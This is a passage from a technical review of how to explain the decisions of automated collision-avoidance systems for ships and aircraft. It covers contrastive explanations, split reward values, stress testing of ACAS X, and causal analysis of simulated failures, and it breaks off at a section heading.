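In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) developed explanations for people who supervise a ship's automatic collision-avoidance system. When the system detects a risk, it proposes a route, and the supervisor either approves it or takes control of the ship.

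The planner creates candidate routes by adding a constant change of speed and a constant change of course to the autopilot's settings. It predicts how the ship and the other vessels would move, and adds up seven costs for each candidate:

- the risk of collision with other vessels;
- breaches of the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea;
- transitions from one kind of behaviour to another;
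- deviation from the autopilot's speed;
- deviation from the autopilot's course;
- change from the previous speed;
- change from the previous course.

The planner proposes the route with the lowest total, which is the fact. A separate program then builds the explanation in four steps.

1. It selects two foils. One is the original route. The other is an alternative of a particular type, such as a turn to port (left), a turn to starboard (right), a lower speed, or a route closer to the original or farther from it. The program takes the cheapest candidate of that type, so the comparison is with the best available port turn, for example, and not with a foolish one.
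2. For each foil, it finds the costs on which the proposed route is cheaper. There is always at least one unless the totals are equal.
3. It selects the cost with the largest gain, f(foil) − f(fact).
4. It converts that cost into something a navigator would recognise and inserts it into a ready-made sentence. Collision risk becomes the distance at the closest point of approach, and a breach of the COLREGs becomes the number of the rule.

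The supervisor therefore gets one reason for each foil. The program also simulates the encounter in advance, in five-second steps. It produces the explanation for the first moment when the planner would depart from the autopilot's settings, so the supervisor can read it before the manoeuvre starts.

### Four officers and four encounters

Jose and colleagues tested the explanations on four experienced mariners who held, or had held, deck officer certificates at management level. Each session lasted 30 to 45 minutes and had four trials, two with one other vessel and two with several. In each trial, the officer watched a video of the encounter on a map, with the proposed route, the original route, the alternative and the explanations. The officer could pause and rewind the video before accepting or declining the proposed route.

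All four officers accepted the proposal in Trials 1 and 2. Three declined it in Trial 3, and one declined it in Trial 4.

Afterwards they answered six questions on a scale from 0 (bad) to 10 (good), with 5 as neutral. They rated the explanations favourably overall, as well as for their usefulness in supervision and in understanding the system's reasoning. They also liked having an alternative route for comparison. They were less certain that the information was enough to decide whether to accept a manoeuvre. Their answers about reacting quickly indicated a higher workload, probably because they had more to read.

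The benefit of explanations seemed to depend on the encounter. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first trial because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought explanations could be useful, and even shorten reaction times, when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations only on request or in complex encounters.

In Trial 3, two vessels were approaching head-on, and the three officers who declined the proposal wanted to talk to them and then carry out a manoeuvre that breaks a COLREG rule. The planner cannot contact another ship, so none of its candidate routes depended on an agreement. No foil could have presented the option these officers preferred, because the method compares only routes that the planner considered, using only the planner's costs. The fourth officer must be the one who told the researchers that the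 alternative route had helped in deciding to accept the proposal.

The study by Jose and colleagues cannot show whether explanations help officers judge a proposed manoeuvre better, and they leave the question open. It had no trials without explanations for comparison, and it did not score the officers' decisions as right or wrong. The higher workload might matter more in a real encounter, because in the simulation the other vessels sailed in straight lines, the system had perfect data on their positions, and the officers could stop the video. The simulated vessel was a highly manoeuvrable boat 8 metres long. One officer expected explanations to be more valuable on large ships, which respond slowly and where each choice matters more. Jose and colleagues also warn of a novelty effect, in which people rate something highly because it is new and lose their enthusiasm later.

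The researchers chose the type of alternative, or foil, for each trial, but three of the four officers would have preferred to choose it themselves. One saw no need for alternatives with a lower speed, because navigators rarely slow down to avoid another ship. A correct explanation of why the system didn't advise slowing down might therefore be of little use to them.

### Splitting the cost of an advisory

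The ship planner keeps its seven costs separate until it adds them up, but the ACAS X table contains only totals. As Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, the table has one value for each combination of situation and advisory. Subtracting one value from another shows how much better a descent is than a climb, but not why it is better.

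Engineers could recover the reasons by splitting the totals. Suppose that the cost of each step has three parts: one for a collision, one for issuing an alert and one for crossing the intruder's altitude. The total for an advisory is the expected sum of these costs over the rest of the encounter. The expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values, so if the policy is fixed,

Q(s, a) = Q_collision(s, a) + Q_alert(s, a) + Q_crossing(s, a)

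A computer can calculate each part backwards in time, as it did the original table:

Q_i(s, a) = C_i(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Q_i(s′, π(s′))

Here i stands for one kind of cost, and π(s′) is the advisory that the existing policy gives in the next situation. The parts still add up to the total after the system interpolates between table entries or averages over its belief state, because both operations are weighted sums.

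Every part of the cost has to be calculated under the same policy. In the earlier example, an advisory cut the chance of a near collision from 5 to 1 per cent. Issuing it had a total cost of 0.02, half for the remaining risk and half for the alert. If the computer instead minimised each part separately, it would get a collision cost of 0.01 by issuing the advisory and an alert cost of zero by not issuing it. The sum, 0.01, is too low because the system can't both issue the advisory and withhold it.

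Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, found the same fault in an earlier learning method, HRA, which trains each part as if the others did not exist. They tested it on a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. Directly below the treasure, the program turned right, into a wall, and stayed there until the game ended. It did this because, as the separate values showed, it predicted that it would collect the gold as well as the treasure if it did not take the treasure yet. They recommend a method that updates every part using the action that is best overall, and they proved that this method converges to the correct parts when the values are in a table.

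Engineers would not need a learning method for ACAS X because they already have the transition probabilities. Three separate tables would take three times as much memory as one, but the extra tables could stay on the ground, where investigators and instructors would use them.

Cone and colleagues trained an experimental network for drones with separate penalties for a near collision, an alert, a reversal and ending an alert. They added the last one because the network could otherwise avoid the reversal penalty by cancelling an advisory and issuing the opposite one a moment later. A pilot who asks "Why is the descend advisory still on?" might need to hear about this penalty, which few people would guess.

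### The worked encounter in costs

The following costs for the worked encounter are invented. A near collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01, so a collision cost of 0.010 corresponds to a 1 per cent chance of a near collision. A climb costs extra because own aircraft would cross the intruder's altitude. Each row assumes the choice holds for the rest of the encounter.

| Choice | Collision | Alert | Crossing | Total |
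|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Climb | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.033 |
| No advisory | 0.080 | 0 | 0 | 0.080 |

Suppose the system advises a descent and the foil is a climb. Descending lowers the collision penalty by 0.008 and the crossing penalty by 0.005, while the alert penalty is the same for both. With the method that Jose and colleagues used on ships, the explanation would be the larger reduction: "Descending lowers the chance of a near collision from 1.8 to 1.0 per cent." This is a fair summary, because descending would still have the lower total penalty if crossing carried none.

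If the foil is issuing no advisory, descending lowers the collision cost by 0.070 but raises the alerting cost by 0.010. The method considers only costs that are lower for the chosen manoeuvre, so its explanation mentions the collision risk and omits the alerting cost. The omission does little harm in this encounter because the reduction in collision cost is seven times the increase in alerting cost.

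Such an explanation would mislead in a closer case. Suppose that the chance of a near collision is 1.5 per cent without an advisory and 0.4 per cent with a descent. The totals are then 0.015 and 0.014, so the system still advises a descent. If the penalty for an alert were 0.012 instead of 0.010, the system would issue no advisory. The explanation "descending lowers the chance of a near collision from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent" sounds decisive and does not show how close the choice was.

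The omission is worse when the system decides not to alert. In the earlier example, the chance of a near collision was 0.5 per cent without an advisory and 0.1 per cent with one. Silence scores better only because alerting carries a penalty, so the explanation would be that silence spares the pilot an alert. It would leave out that silence makes a near collision five times as likely, which is the first thing an investigator would want to know.

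Juozapaitis and colleagues offer a remedy, the minimal sufficient explanation, which can include disadvantages. In terms of costs, it works as follows:

1. Add up all the costs on which the fact is worse than the foil.
2. Take the costs on which the fact is better, starting with the largest saving, until the savings exceed that sum. These are the critical advantages.
3. Set aside the smallest critical advantage and add up the rest. Then find the fewest disadvantages that together exceed this amount. These are the critical disadvantages, and they show why every advantage from step 2 was necessary.

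For descending instead of no advisory, step 1 gives 0.010 for the alert. The 0.070 reduction in collision cost exceeds this, so collision is the only critical advantage. Without it, the remaining advantages total zero, which is less than the alert cost, so the alert is a critical disadvantage. The explanation is then "Descending lowers the collision cost by 0.070, which outweighs the 0.010 for the alert." When the system stays silent, the explanation would also include the higher risk of a near collision.

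A descent is at least as good as a climb on every cost term. In such cases, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave the explanation empty to indicate that the chosen action has no disadvantages. A pilot would probably still want to know on which terms the descent is better.

With only three or four costs, it may be simplest to show them all. Juozapaitis and colleagues draw the differences as a bar chart with one bar for each cost, and describe the minimal version as a way to avoid overwhelming people when there are many costs. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) supports showing them all. Participants in its user study often preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones, and the complete ones were never worse, at least when they were a reasonable size. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) adds a saliency map for each bar. For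 an aircraft, these maps could show that the intruder's vertical rate strongly affects the collision cost but hardly affects the alert cost.

### From costs to consequences

A bar of 0.070 means little to a pilot, so an explanation for operators has to put it in terms they understand. Many researchers avoid this problem by describing outcomes instead of values. Saulières counts 16 works that explain an action by the situations likely to follow it, and ten that use the expected reward.

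Jose and colleagues could translate collision risk into a distance because their measure compares one predicted path for each vessel. ACAS X averages over many paths, so a single distance can misrepresent why it advises a manoeuvre. In the worked encounter, descending leaves the larger gap if the intruder keeps its rate of descent, but climbing leaves the larger gap if the intruder descends faster. The chance of a near collision is closer to what the table contains, though it is only as accurate as the model of intruders and pilots used to calculate it.

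With a real cost table, "Why not climb?" is also a question about advising a climb now, rather than about climbing throughout the encounter. The entry for a climb assumes that the system advises a climb now and then gives the lowest-cost advice from the next second onwards, which may include a reversal to a descent. Its cost could therefore be only slightly higher than that of a descent, even in an encounter where climbing all the way would be dangerous. To compare two whole manoeuvres, engineers would have to calculate the costs of a second policy that continues the climb.

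*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) makes this kind of comparison between the expected outcomes of a learned policy and those of any other policy. In a small study, 82 people who saw sample explanations for one simple task preferred those with ample information, and preferred explanations of a whole policy to explanations of the next action. The researchers caution that the best next action was usually obvious in this task, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. A pilot in the middle of an encounter may well prefer a brief explanation of the next action, but an instructor or investigator would have time for the longer comparison.

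### Split values in air traffic control

*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) cites one work that uses split rewards to make collision avoidance interpretable, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology by Hermans (2021), *Towards Explainable Automation for Air Traffic Control using Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. The thesis concerns an air traffic controller's task of keeping two aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart, starting several minutes before they would meet.

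Every ten seconds, the network turns one of the aircraft by 5 or 10 degrees to either side, keeps its heading, or sends it directly to its exit point. Hermans split the reward into three parts:

- a penalty of 100 for losing separation;
- a penalty of 5 for each turn, because controllers try to give few instructions;
- a reward of up to 1 per step for heading towards the exit point, which falls as the aircraft deviates.

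The network learned a separate value for each part. In one encounter where the paths crossed at 45 degrees, it turned the aircraft 10 degrees four times to pass behind the other one, waited, then resumed course. Ten seconds into the encounter, most of the values made sense. Keeping the heading and flying directly to the exit point scored best on direction. Turning to pass in front scored worse than turning to pass behind on direction and the number of turns, because it would have required a longer detour and more instructions. The conflict value was lowest for a turn of only 5 degrees towards the rear of the other aircraft, which Hermans attributes to the extra time the aircraft would need to get clear.

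At 40 seconds, the network's conflict value was positive, but the true value cannot be above zero because the only reward in that part is a penalty. Hermans suspects that the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights caused the error, since Juozapaitis and colleagues had traced a similar error to that algorithm. Small positive values can arise early in training and then spread, because the network uses its own estimates as training targets.

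The split was useful to the designer, who would probably not have noticed the error from the total alone. But because of the error, an explanation built from these values would have been wrong, even though the aircraft avoided the conflict. Hermans acknowledges that the values were not yet accurate, and did not test whether they help users. Razzaghi and colleagues still describe learned systems for keeping aircraft apart as black boxes that cannot explain their decisions.

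In *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) split the reward into two parts, safety and goal, and train one network for each. Their system steers one aircraft to a target in two dimensions, through traffic on fixed routes, by changing its speed and heading. The goal part has a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty of 0.0001 for each step. The safety part has a penalty of 1 for a collision and 0.5 for a loss of separation. They derive the split from the same rule about expected sums.

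Two situations illustrate the result. In the safe one, the safety network rated all actions about equally, so the goal network determined the choice, which was to accelerate and turn right. In the dangerous one, the goal network favoured accelerating and turning left, towards the target, but the safety network gave that action a very low value and favoured turning right. The combined choice was to accelerate and keep the heading. With "turn left" as the foil, the explanation is that turning left would reach the target sooner but was too dangerous.

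The numbers are less convincing than the example. Wang and colleagues report a safety value of 0.1352 for the safe situation and −0.0013 for the dangerous one, and call this an accurate measure of safety. The safe situation correctly gets the higher value, but the safety part contains only penalties, so no correct value can be above zero. Wang and colleagues do not remark on this error, which is the same one Hermans found.

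Their system also rejects any action whose safety value is below the average for all actions, then chooses the remaining action with the best total of the two values. This seems to have made flights safer but slower. In 500 simulated cases with ten traffic routes, the collision rate was 2.0 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for a network that used the same information about nearby aircraft but only a single value. The average flight took 316 steps instead of 217.

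The rejection rule complicates the explanation because it can reject the action with the highest total. Unless all values are equal, some are below average, so the rule rejects actions even when all of them are safe. A contrastive explanation for this system would therefore need to show whether the foil had a lower total or was rejected before the totals were compared.

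## Explaining why an encounter ended in a near collision

An advisory can be the right choice and still end in a near collision. In the worked encounter, the intruder is 250 ft above and descending at 600 ft/min, 20 seconds before closest approach. The simplified TCAS rule advises a descent, which should leave a vertical gap of 425 ft. Suppose the intruder's descent rate increases to 3,000 ft/min just as the pilot hears the advisory, then drops to 1,500 ft/min after five seconds. The intruder reaches the own aircraft's altitude just as the pilot starts to descend, also at 1,500 ft/min. If the system does not reverse its advice, both aircraft descend together and the gap at closest approach is zero. If the pilot had stayed level, the intruder would have passed 375 ft below.

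Relative altitude, vertical rates and tau still explain why the advice was to descend, but the near collision depended on what both aircraft did over the next 20 seconds. Designers and certifiers need an explanation of the outcome as well, because they have to decide whether to change the logic or accept the risk.

### Searching for likely failures

Near collisions are so rare, even in simulation, that engineers first need an efficient way to find some. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) simulated encounters between aircraft that carried a prototype of ACAS X. An ordinary simulation chooses the pilots' maneuvers at random when they have no advisory. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning program chooses them instead and tries to find the most probable events that lead to a near collision.

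Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give a fuller account. The program's reward for one simulated encounter is

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R if there is a near collision, or Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d if there is not

where p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability density of the random events at time t, R is a fixed bonus and d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. The distance term guides the program towards near collisions before it has found any. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, the first term then favours the likeliest of the near collisions. The program controls only the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator, so it can test software whose inner workings are hidden.

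The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none. Lee and colleagues sorted the results by hand. In some encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, as in the example above. In others, a pilot first manoeuvred against the advisory, or one aircraft suddenly accelerated towards the other. Several of the three-aircraft cases revealed a weakness in the logic itself, which the developers already knew about. The systems coordinate in pairs, so all three aircraft could receive conflicting messages and end up with instructions to fly at the same vertical rate.

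Stress testing can also compare two systems by running them in parallel and looking for encounters in which only one fails. From 2,700 starting points, Lee and colleagues found 28 flight paths that ended in a near collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS, and 39 that did so only under TCAS. In some of the 28, ACAS X alerted later than TCAS and had too little time to deal with high vertical rates. Alerting later is also one reason ACAS X issues fewer unnecessary alerts, so a designer has to weigh that benefit against the lost time.

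The simulator limited which causes an explanation could identify. Its sensors had no noise, its pilots always followed advisories after a fixed delay, and traffic alerts had no effect on them. It therefore could not produce a near collision caused by a bad altitude reading or a pilot who ignored the advisory.

### Rules that cover a whole encounter

Sorting hundreds of near collisions by hand is impractical. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues automated the task with grammar-based decision trees in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (2017). These trees sort complete encounters by how they ended, unlike the trees that imitate a policy.

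The data came from stress tests of a later ACAS X prototype and contained 10,000 encounters, 863 of which ended in a near collision. Each encounter had 77 variables, recorded once a second for 50 seconds. The variables covered the state of each aircraft, the pilots' commands, and the state and output of each collision-avoidance system.

An ordinary decision tree would treat this as 77 × 50 = 3,850 separate inputs and test them one at a time. Suppose the opening example starts at second 20 of the recording. At second 24 the intruder is 50 ft above, so the test "relative altitude at second 24 is below 100 ft" detects the events. If the same events start two seconds later, the relative altitude at second 24 is 150 ft and the test misses them.

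A grammar-based tree can instead ask whether something happens at any time. Its questions use temporal logic, in which F means "at some point" and G means "at all times". Here is a rule of this type, made up for the opening example:

F(advisory active ∧ ¬pilot responding ∧ |relative altitude| < 100 ft)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". In plain English, the rule is "At some point, an advisory is active, the pilot is not yet responding, and the aircraft are less than 100 ft apart in altitude." To evaluate it, a computer checks all three conditions at each second:

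| Seconds after advisory | Pilot responding | Relative altitude, opening example | Relative altitude, original encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 250 ft | 250 ft |
| 1 | No | 200 ft | 240 ft |
| 2 | No | 150 ft | 230 ft |
| 3 | No | 100 ft | 220 ft |
| 4 | No | 50 ft | 210 ft |
| 5 | Yes | 0 ft | 200 ft |

In the opening example, all three conditions hold at four seconds, so the rule is true. In the original encounter, the aircraft are never that close before the pilot responds, so the rule is false. The conditions must all hold in the same second. An encounter would not satisfy the rule if the aircraft were close in altitude at first but received an advisory only after they had separated.

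The grammar is a list of permitted substitutions. A rule might start as "at some point, [condition]", where "[condition]" is a blank. The computer can fill the blank with a yes-or-no variable, a comparison between a variable and a number, or two new conditions joined by "and", and it continues until no blanks remain. Each substitution has a matching English phrase, so software can translate the finished rule into English automatically. The grammar for ACAS X also prevents meaningless comparisons. For instance, it allows headings to be compared only with angles, and vertical rates only with values between −80 and 80 ft/s.

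To build the tree, the computer searches for the rule that best separates near collisions from the other encounters. The most successful search method was genetic programming, which creates many random rules, favours the better ones, swaps parts between them and replaces other parts at random. The computer then splits the encounters by that rule and repeats the search on each group. It stops splitting a group when all its encounters ended the same way or the tree reaches its depth limit.

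The best rule is the one with the lowest value of

w₁ × impurity + w₂ × length

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the balance between accuracy and brevity. If a share f of the encounters on one side ended in a near collision, the impurity of that side is 2f(1 − f), which is zero when all of them ended the same way. The published formula adds the impurities of the two sides without weighting them by the number of encounters on each side. A rule that was true of 950 encounters, 800 of them near collisions, would have a total impurity of 0.28. A rule that was true of only two encounters, both near collisions, would have 0.16 and would therefore score better, although it leaves 861 near collisions unexplained. Standard decision trees weight each side by its size, which would make the first rule score better.

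### The groups and their accuracy

With four levels of questions, one of the resulting trees sorted the encounters into 16 groups, six of them for near collisions. Lee and colleagues describe three of the six:

- **Group 1:** The aircraft are safely separated in altitude until one accelerates rapidly towards the other. In one case, the climb rate jumped five seconds before the near collision, which is as long as a pilot takes to respond. This group contains only two encounters, perhaps because of the formula's preference for small, pure groups.
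- **Group 5:** The aircraft cross in altitude early on and begin to move apart, so the system withholds an advisory to avoid a needless alert. They then turn back towards each other.
- **Group 6:** The aircraft receive their first advisories at different times and cross in altitude before the first pilot responds. Following the advisories brings them closer, and the correction comes too late.

Groups 1 and 6 closely resemble two of the types the researchers had found by hand. However, the group descriptions include information that a rule could not. Lee and colleagues publish them without the rules, and their explanation of why the system gave no advice in group 5 comes from their knowledge of ACAS X, not from the tree.

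They tested the method on encounters they had kept out of training, and averaged the results over 20 random splits of the data. Recall is the share of encounters with a given outcome that the method recognised, and precision is the share of its predictions of that outcome that were correct. The table gives both as percentages, averaged over the two outcomes.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
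|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar-based tree (genetic programming) | 95.9 | 85.5 | 90.5 |
| Ordinary decision tree | 93.8 | 80.3 | 80.8 |
| Random forest | 92.5 | 89.6 | 57.8 |
| Naive Bayes (a simple probability model) | 87.1 | 68.0 | 81.9 |

Accuracy is a weak measure here, because a method that always predicted a safe outcome would score 91.4 per cent. Recall shows the grammar's advantage more clearly, because the same method would score only 50 per cent on it. The averages imply that the grammar-based tree recognised about 84 per cent of the near collisions, and that just over a quarter of the encounters it classed as near collisions had ended safely.

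The rules were short, averaging 5.4 symbols each. A group's full description combines the answers to up to four rules, so it could reach about 20 symbols. NASA's open-source software package AdaStress includes both stress testing and grammar-based trees.

### From the simulator to real traffic

A group's share of the data does not show how common such encounters are in the air. Near collisions made up 8.6 per cent of this data set because the stress tests were designed to find them. Lee and colleagues cite a set of almost six million encounters, using a later version of ACAS X, in which the figure was about 0.017 per cent, roughly one five-hundredth as high.

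If the tree's error rates stayed the same in that larger set, it would still recognise 84 per cent of near collisions and wrongly flag 3 per cent of safe encounters. But safe encounters would be so much more common that only about one flagged encounter in 200 would be a near collision. The tree would therefore make a poor warning system, even though it suits an engineer who is sorting known failures.

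Stress testing assigns a likelihood to each encounter it finds, but only for comparison with other encounters. The example of crossing during the pilot's delay had a likelihood of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and one of the three-aircraft conflicts had 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. These are probability densities, so they don't convert directly into near collisions per year.

### Testing what the failure depended on

A rule can separate near collisions from safe encounters without identifying a cause. For example, the rule "at some point, the advisory reverses" might separate them well because systems reverse their advice when an encounter is already going wrong, so forbidding reversals could make matters worse. To test for a cause, engineers have to change something in the encounter and run it again.

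Researchers have recently developed systematic ways to explain crashes in simulated self-driving cars. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) looked for sufficient explanations, which are sets of obstacles, all of them needed, that reproduce a crash when the rest of the track is empty. In crashes on tracks with 15 obstacles, the median explanation contained only three.

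*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) added necessary explanations, which are minimal sets of obstacles whose removal from the original scene prevents the crash. In its example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore does not prevent the crash, while removing 1 and 3 together does. Engineers need a sufficient explanation to reproduce a failure and a necessary one to prevent it.

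Both definitions concern one particular crash, identified by the obstacle that the car hits. Otherwise, a set of obstacles that caused a different crash further along the track could pass as an explanation. However, removing a "necessary" set guarantees only that the car avoids the original crash, and the car might still hit something else.

The same reasoning applies to the opening example, with events in place of obstacles. Three things differ from an ideal encounter: the intruder speeds up during the first five seconds, it keeps descending at 1,500 ft/min afterwards, and the pilot takes five seconds to respond. Changing any one of them prevents the near collision:

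| Change | Gap at closest approach |
|---|---|
| None | 0 ft |
| Intruder descends at 600 ft/min for the first five seconds | 200 ft |
| Intruder descends at 600 ft/min after the first five seconds | 225 ft |
| Pilot responds at once | 125 ft |

Each event is therefore a necessary explanation by itself, but only all three together are sufficient. This matches the stress tests, in which Lee and colleagues rarely found a near collision with a single cause. The calculation does not determine which event to blame or which to fix. A designer would probably treat the pilot's delay as given, as the car researchers treat the shape of the track, and so leave it out of the explanation. The result also depends on the choice of 600 ft/min as the intruder's normal vertical rate. A normal rate has to be chosen because an aircraft always has some vertical rate, whereas an obstacle can be absent.

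### The search for a repair

Testing every combination of obstacles would take too many simulations, so Yaacov and colleagues first make 50 random sets of removals. They rank the obstacles by degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary set that contains the obstacle. They then remove obstacles in that order until the crash no longer happens, and look for the smallest subset that is enough.

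They tested this on 1,500 crashes by neural-network drivers in two simulators, LiteRacer and the more demanding MetaDrive, on tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles. The method had to explain why the driver hit a particular obstacle, so it could not remove that obstacle. Depending on the track and the number of obstacles, it needed between 52 and 2,305 simulation runs, compared with 159 to 3,169 for an exhaustive search. The savings were often small in MetaDrive.

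They also used necessary explanations to produce counterfactuals, which here are similar scenes without the crash. They used a third of the simulation budget to find necessary sets and the rest to move the obstacles in those sets. They compared the results with those from random changes and from DeCaF, a debugging tool introduced in *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026).

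DeCaF learns from earlier simulations to predict whether a test will pass, searches for a passing test close to the failing one, and checks it in the simulator. It then summarises the repairs as a condition on the inputs. In one example, an engine exceeds its speed limit, and the condition for avoiding this includes keeping the throttle at or below 54.5 for the first 7.14 seconds. On 402 failing tests of three automotive systems, its most successful version repaired an average of 82 per cent.

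That version takes its repairs from the nearest passing tests already run, which may differ from the failing test in ways that don't matter. Ghazal and colleagues checked for this by undoing the changes to one input at a time to see whether the failure returned. In a system of five cars following one another, the changes were necessary in only 13 per cent of the successful repairs.

With a limit of 400 runs, necessary explanations and random changes both prevented every crash in LiteRacer, while DeCaF failed to prevent some. In MetaDrive, no method prevented every crash, but necessary explanations had the highest success rate on every track. Among crashes that all three methods could prevent, necessary explanations also required the smallest changes in 74 of 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles. On a short, narrow, winding LiteRacer track with 19 obstacles, for example, the average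 change was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random changes. DeCaF was designed for signals that vary over time, so a test on fixed obstacles may understate how well it works.

The degree of responsibility treats removing an obstacle and moving it slightly as equal changes. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes into account how far an obstacle has to move, and reports that this guides the search better. Such a measure would suit aircraft, because it could show how much less sharply the intruder would have had to descend to avoid the near collision. But the obstacles in these studies stay still, whereas an intruder may carry its own collision-avoidance system and respond to the change.

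### What a pilot could do with the finding

An explanation of a near collision can identify an action that would have prevented it, but the same action may be unsafe in the next encounter. In the opening example, staying level would have worked only because the intruder changed its descent after the advisory. In the original encounter, without that change, staying level leaves a gap of just 50 ft. The two encounters look the same to the pilot when the "descend" advisory sounds, because the intruder changes its descent only afterwards.

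The ACAS X developers used the findings from stress testing to assess risk and improve the system. Instructors could also turn the groups into simulator exercises, particularly on aircraft crossing in altitude during the pilot's delay. The opening example would show why a pilot should respond promptly and be ready for a reversal. An immediate descent would have left 125 ft between the aircraft. If the system had reversed its advice after five seconds, and the pilot had begun to climb at 1,500 ft/min three seconds later, the gap would have been 600 ft.

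## What explanations in terms of time and altitude leave out

ACAS X can give different advice in two encounters with the same tau, relative altitude and vertical rates. The natural explanation for the advice in the worked encounter, "Descend, because the intruder is 250 ft above, descending at 600 ft/min and 20 seconds away", is therefore incomplete. In *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2013) plotted the advice of a prototype by simulating encounters with realistic sensor errors and sorting the results into cells by time and altitude. Encounters in the same cell could receive different advice, so they coloured each cell by its most frequent advisory.

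Some of the missing influences, such as sensor errors and messages from other aircraft, arise in flight. Others come from choices engineers made years earlier, when they computed the table. To help fill this gap, the advisory could include a reason code, a word or short phrase such as "too low to descend".

### Uncertain positions

TCAS works from a single best estimate of where the intruder is. ACAS X, as Katz and colleagues explain, averages the cost of each advisory over its belief state, the set of possible situations with a probability for each. In symbols,

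average cost of a = Σ b(s) × Q(s, a)

where b(s) is the probability of situation s and Q(s, a) is the cost of advisory a in that situation.

Suppose that the sensors leave two possibilities in the worked encounter. The costs are invented:

| Intruder's altitude | Probability | Descend | Climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 ft above | 60% | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| 150 ft above | 40% | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| Average cost | | 0.036 | 0.0278 |

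The advice is to climb, although the most likely altitude favours descending. The simplified TCAS rule gives a descent above 200 ft, so it would also give one at the mean altitude of 210 ft. The table might also show a lower cost for descending at 210 ft, 0.027 compared with 0.029 for climbing.

The system advises a climb because wrongly descending carries a larger penalty than wrongly climbing. If the intruder is really 250 ft above, the penalty for climbing is 0.013 higher than for descending. If it is 150 ft above, the penalty for descending is 0.040 higher than for climbing. The system would therefore advise a descent only if the probability that the intruder is 250 ft above were more than about 75 per cent. A pilot whose display shows the intruder 200 ft above would hear an instruction to climb towards it, and no single altitude would explain why.

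Tau is uncertain too, because either aircraft may turn. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer calculated the probability that the aircraft would lose horizontal separation after each number of seconds up to 39, and assigned the remaining probability to "later or never". Their prototype used these probabilities to average the costs. In the first example of costs, an advisory cut the chance of a near collision from 5 to 1 per cent, at a cost of 0.01 for the alert. If there is only a 20 per cent chance that the aircraft will lose horizontal separation at all, those figures fall to 1 and 0.2 per cent. The expected cost is then 0.010 without the advisory and 0.012 with it, so the system does not issue it. In both cases, any loss of separation would happen in 20 seconds, so that time alone does not explain why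 the system's decision differs.

This difference shows up in recorded traffic. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, replayed more than 100,000 real TCAS encounters using ACAS X. In nearly 40 per cent of the encounters in which TCAS told a pilot to cross the intruder's altitude, ACAS X gave no advisory. Many of those aircraft would have passed at a safe horizontal distance.

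A code such as "position uncertain" would not explain to a pilot why the advice is to go up instead of down, and it might even encourage the pilot to trust the display over the advisory. The code could prompt an investigator to look up the possible situations, their probabilities and the average costs, which together fully explain the choice.

### Earlier advice and the pilot's response

The table has an input for the previous advisory, but the advice can also depend on how long ago the pilot heard it. Suppose that a climb advisory is already active in the worked encounter and the pilot has not yet responded, so the own aircraft is still level. The contrastive example put the costs at 0.020 for a descent and 0.033 for a climb, each including 0.010 for a new alert. That 0.010 no longer applies, but a reversal adds 0.008 in Asmar and Kochenderfer's prototype. If the risks of collision have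 not changed, the totals become 0.018 for a descent and 0.023 for a climb, so the system should reverse its advice.

However, the prototype adds another 0.05 to any reversal within ten seconds of the last change. This brings the descent to 0.068, so the climb advisory stays. After ten seconds, the same altitude, vertical rates and tau would lead to a descent.

ACAS X also estimates the probability that the pilot is following the advisory, by comparing the aircraft's vertical rate with the expected rate. In one of Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's simulations, this probability took ten seconds to reach 95 per cent after the pilot began to respond. Two aircraft with the same vertical rate and active advisory can therefore receive different advice if they moved differently over the past few seconds.

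Pilots hardly need a reason code for the previous advisory, since they have just heard it. They can learn in training that the system is less likely to change an advisory in the first few seconds. Investigators need the time of each advisory and the system's estimate of the pilot's response.

### Costs added in flight

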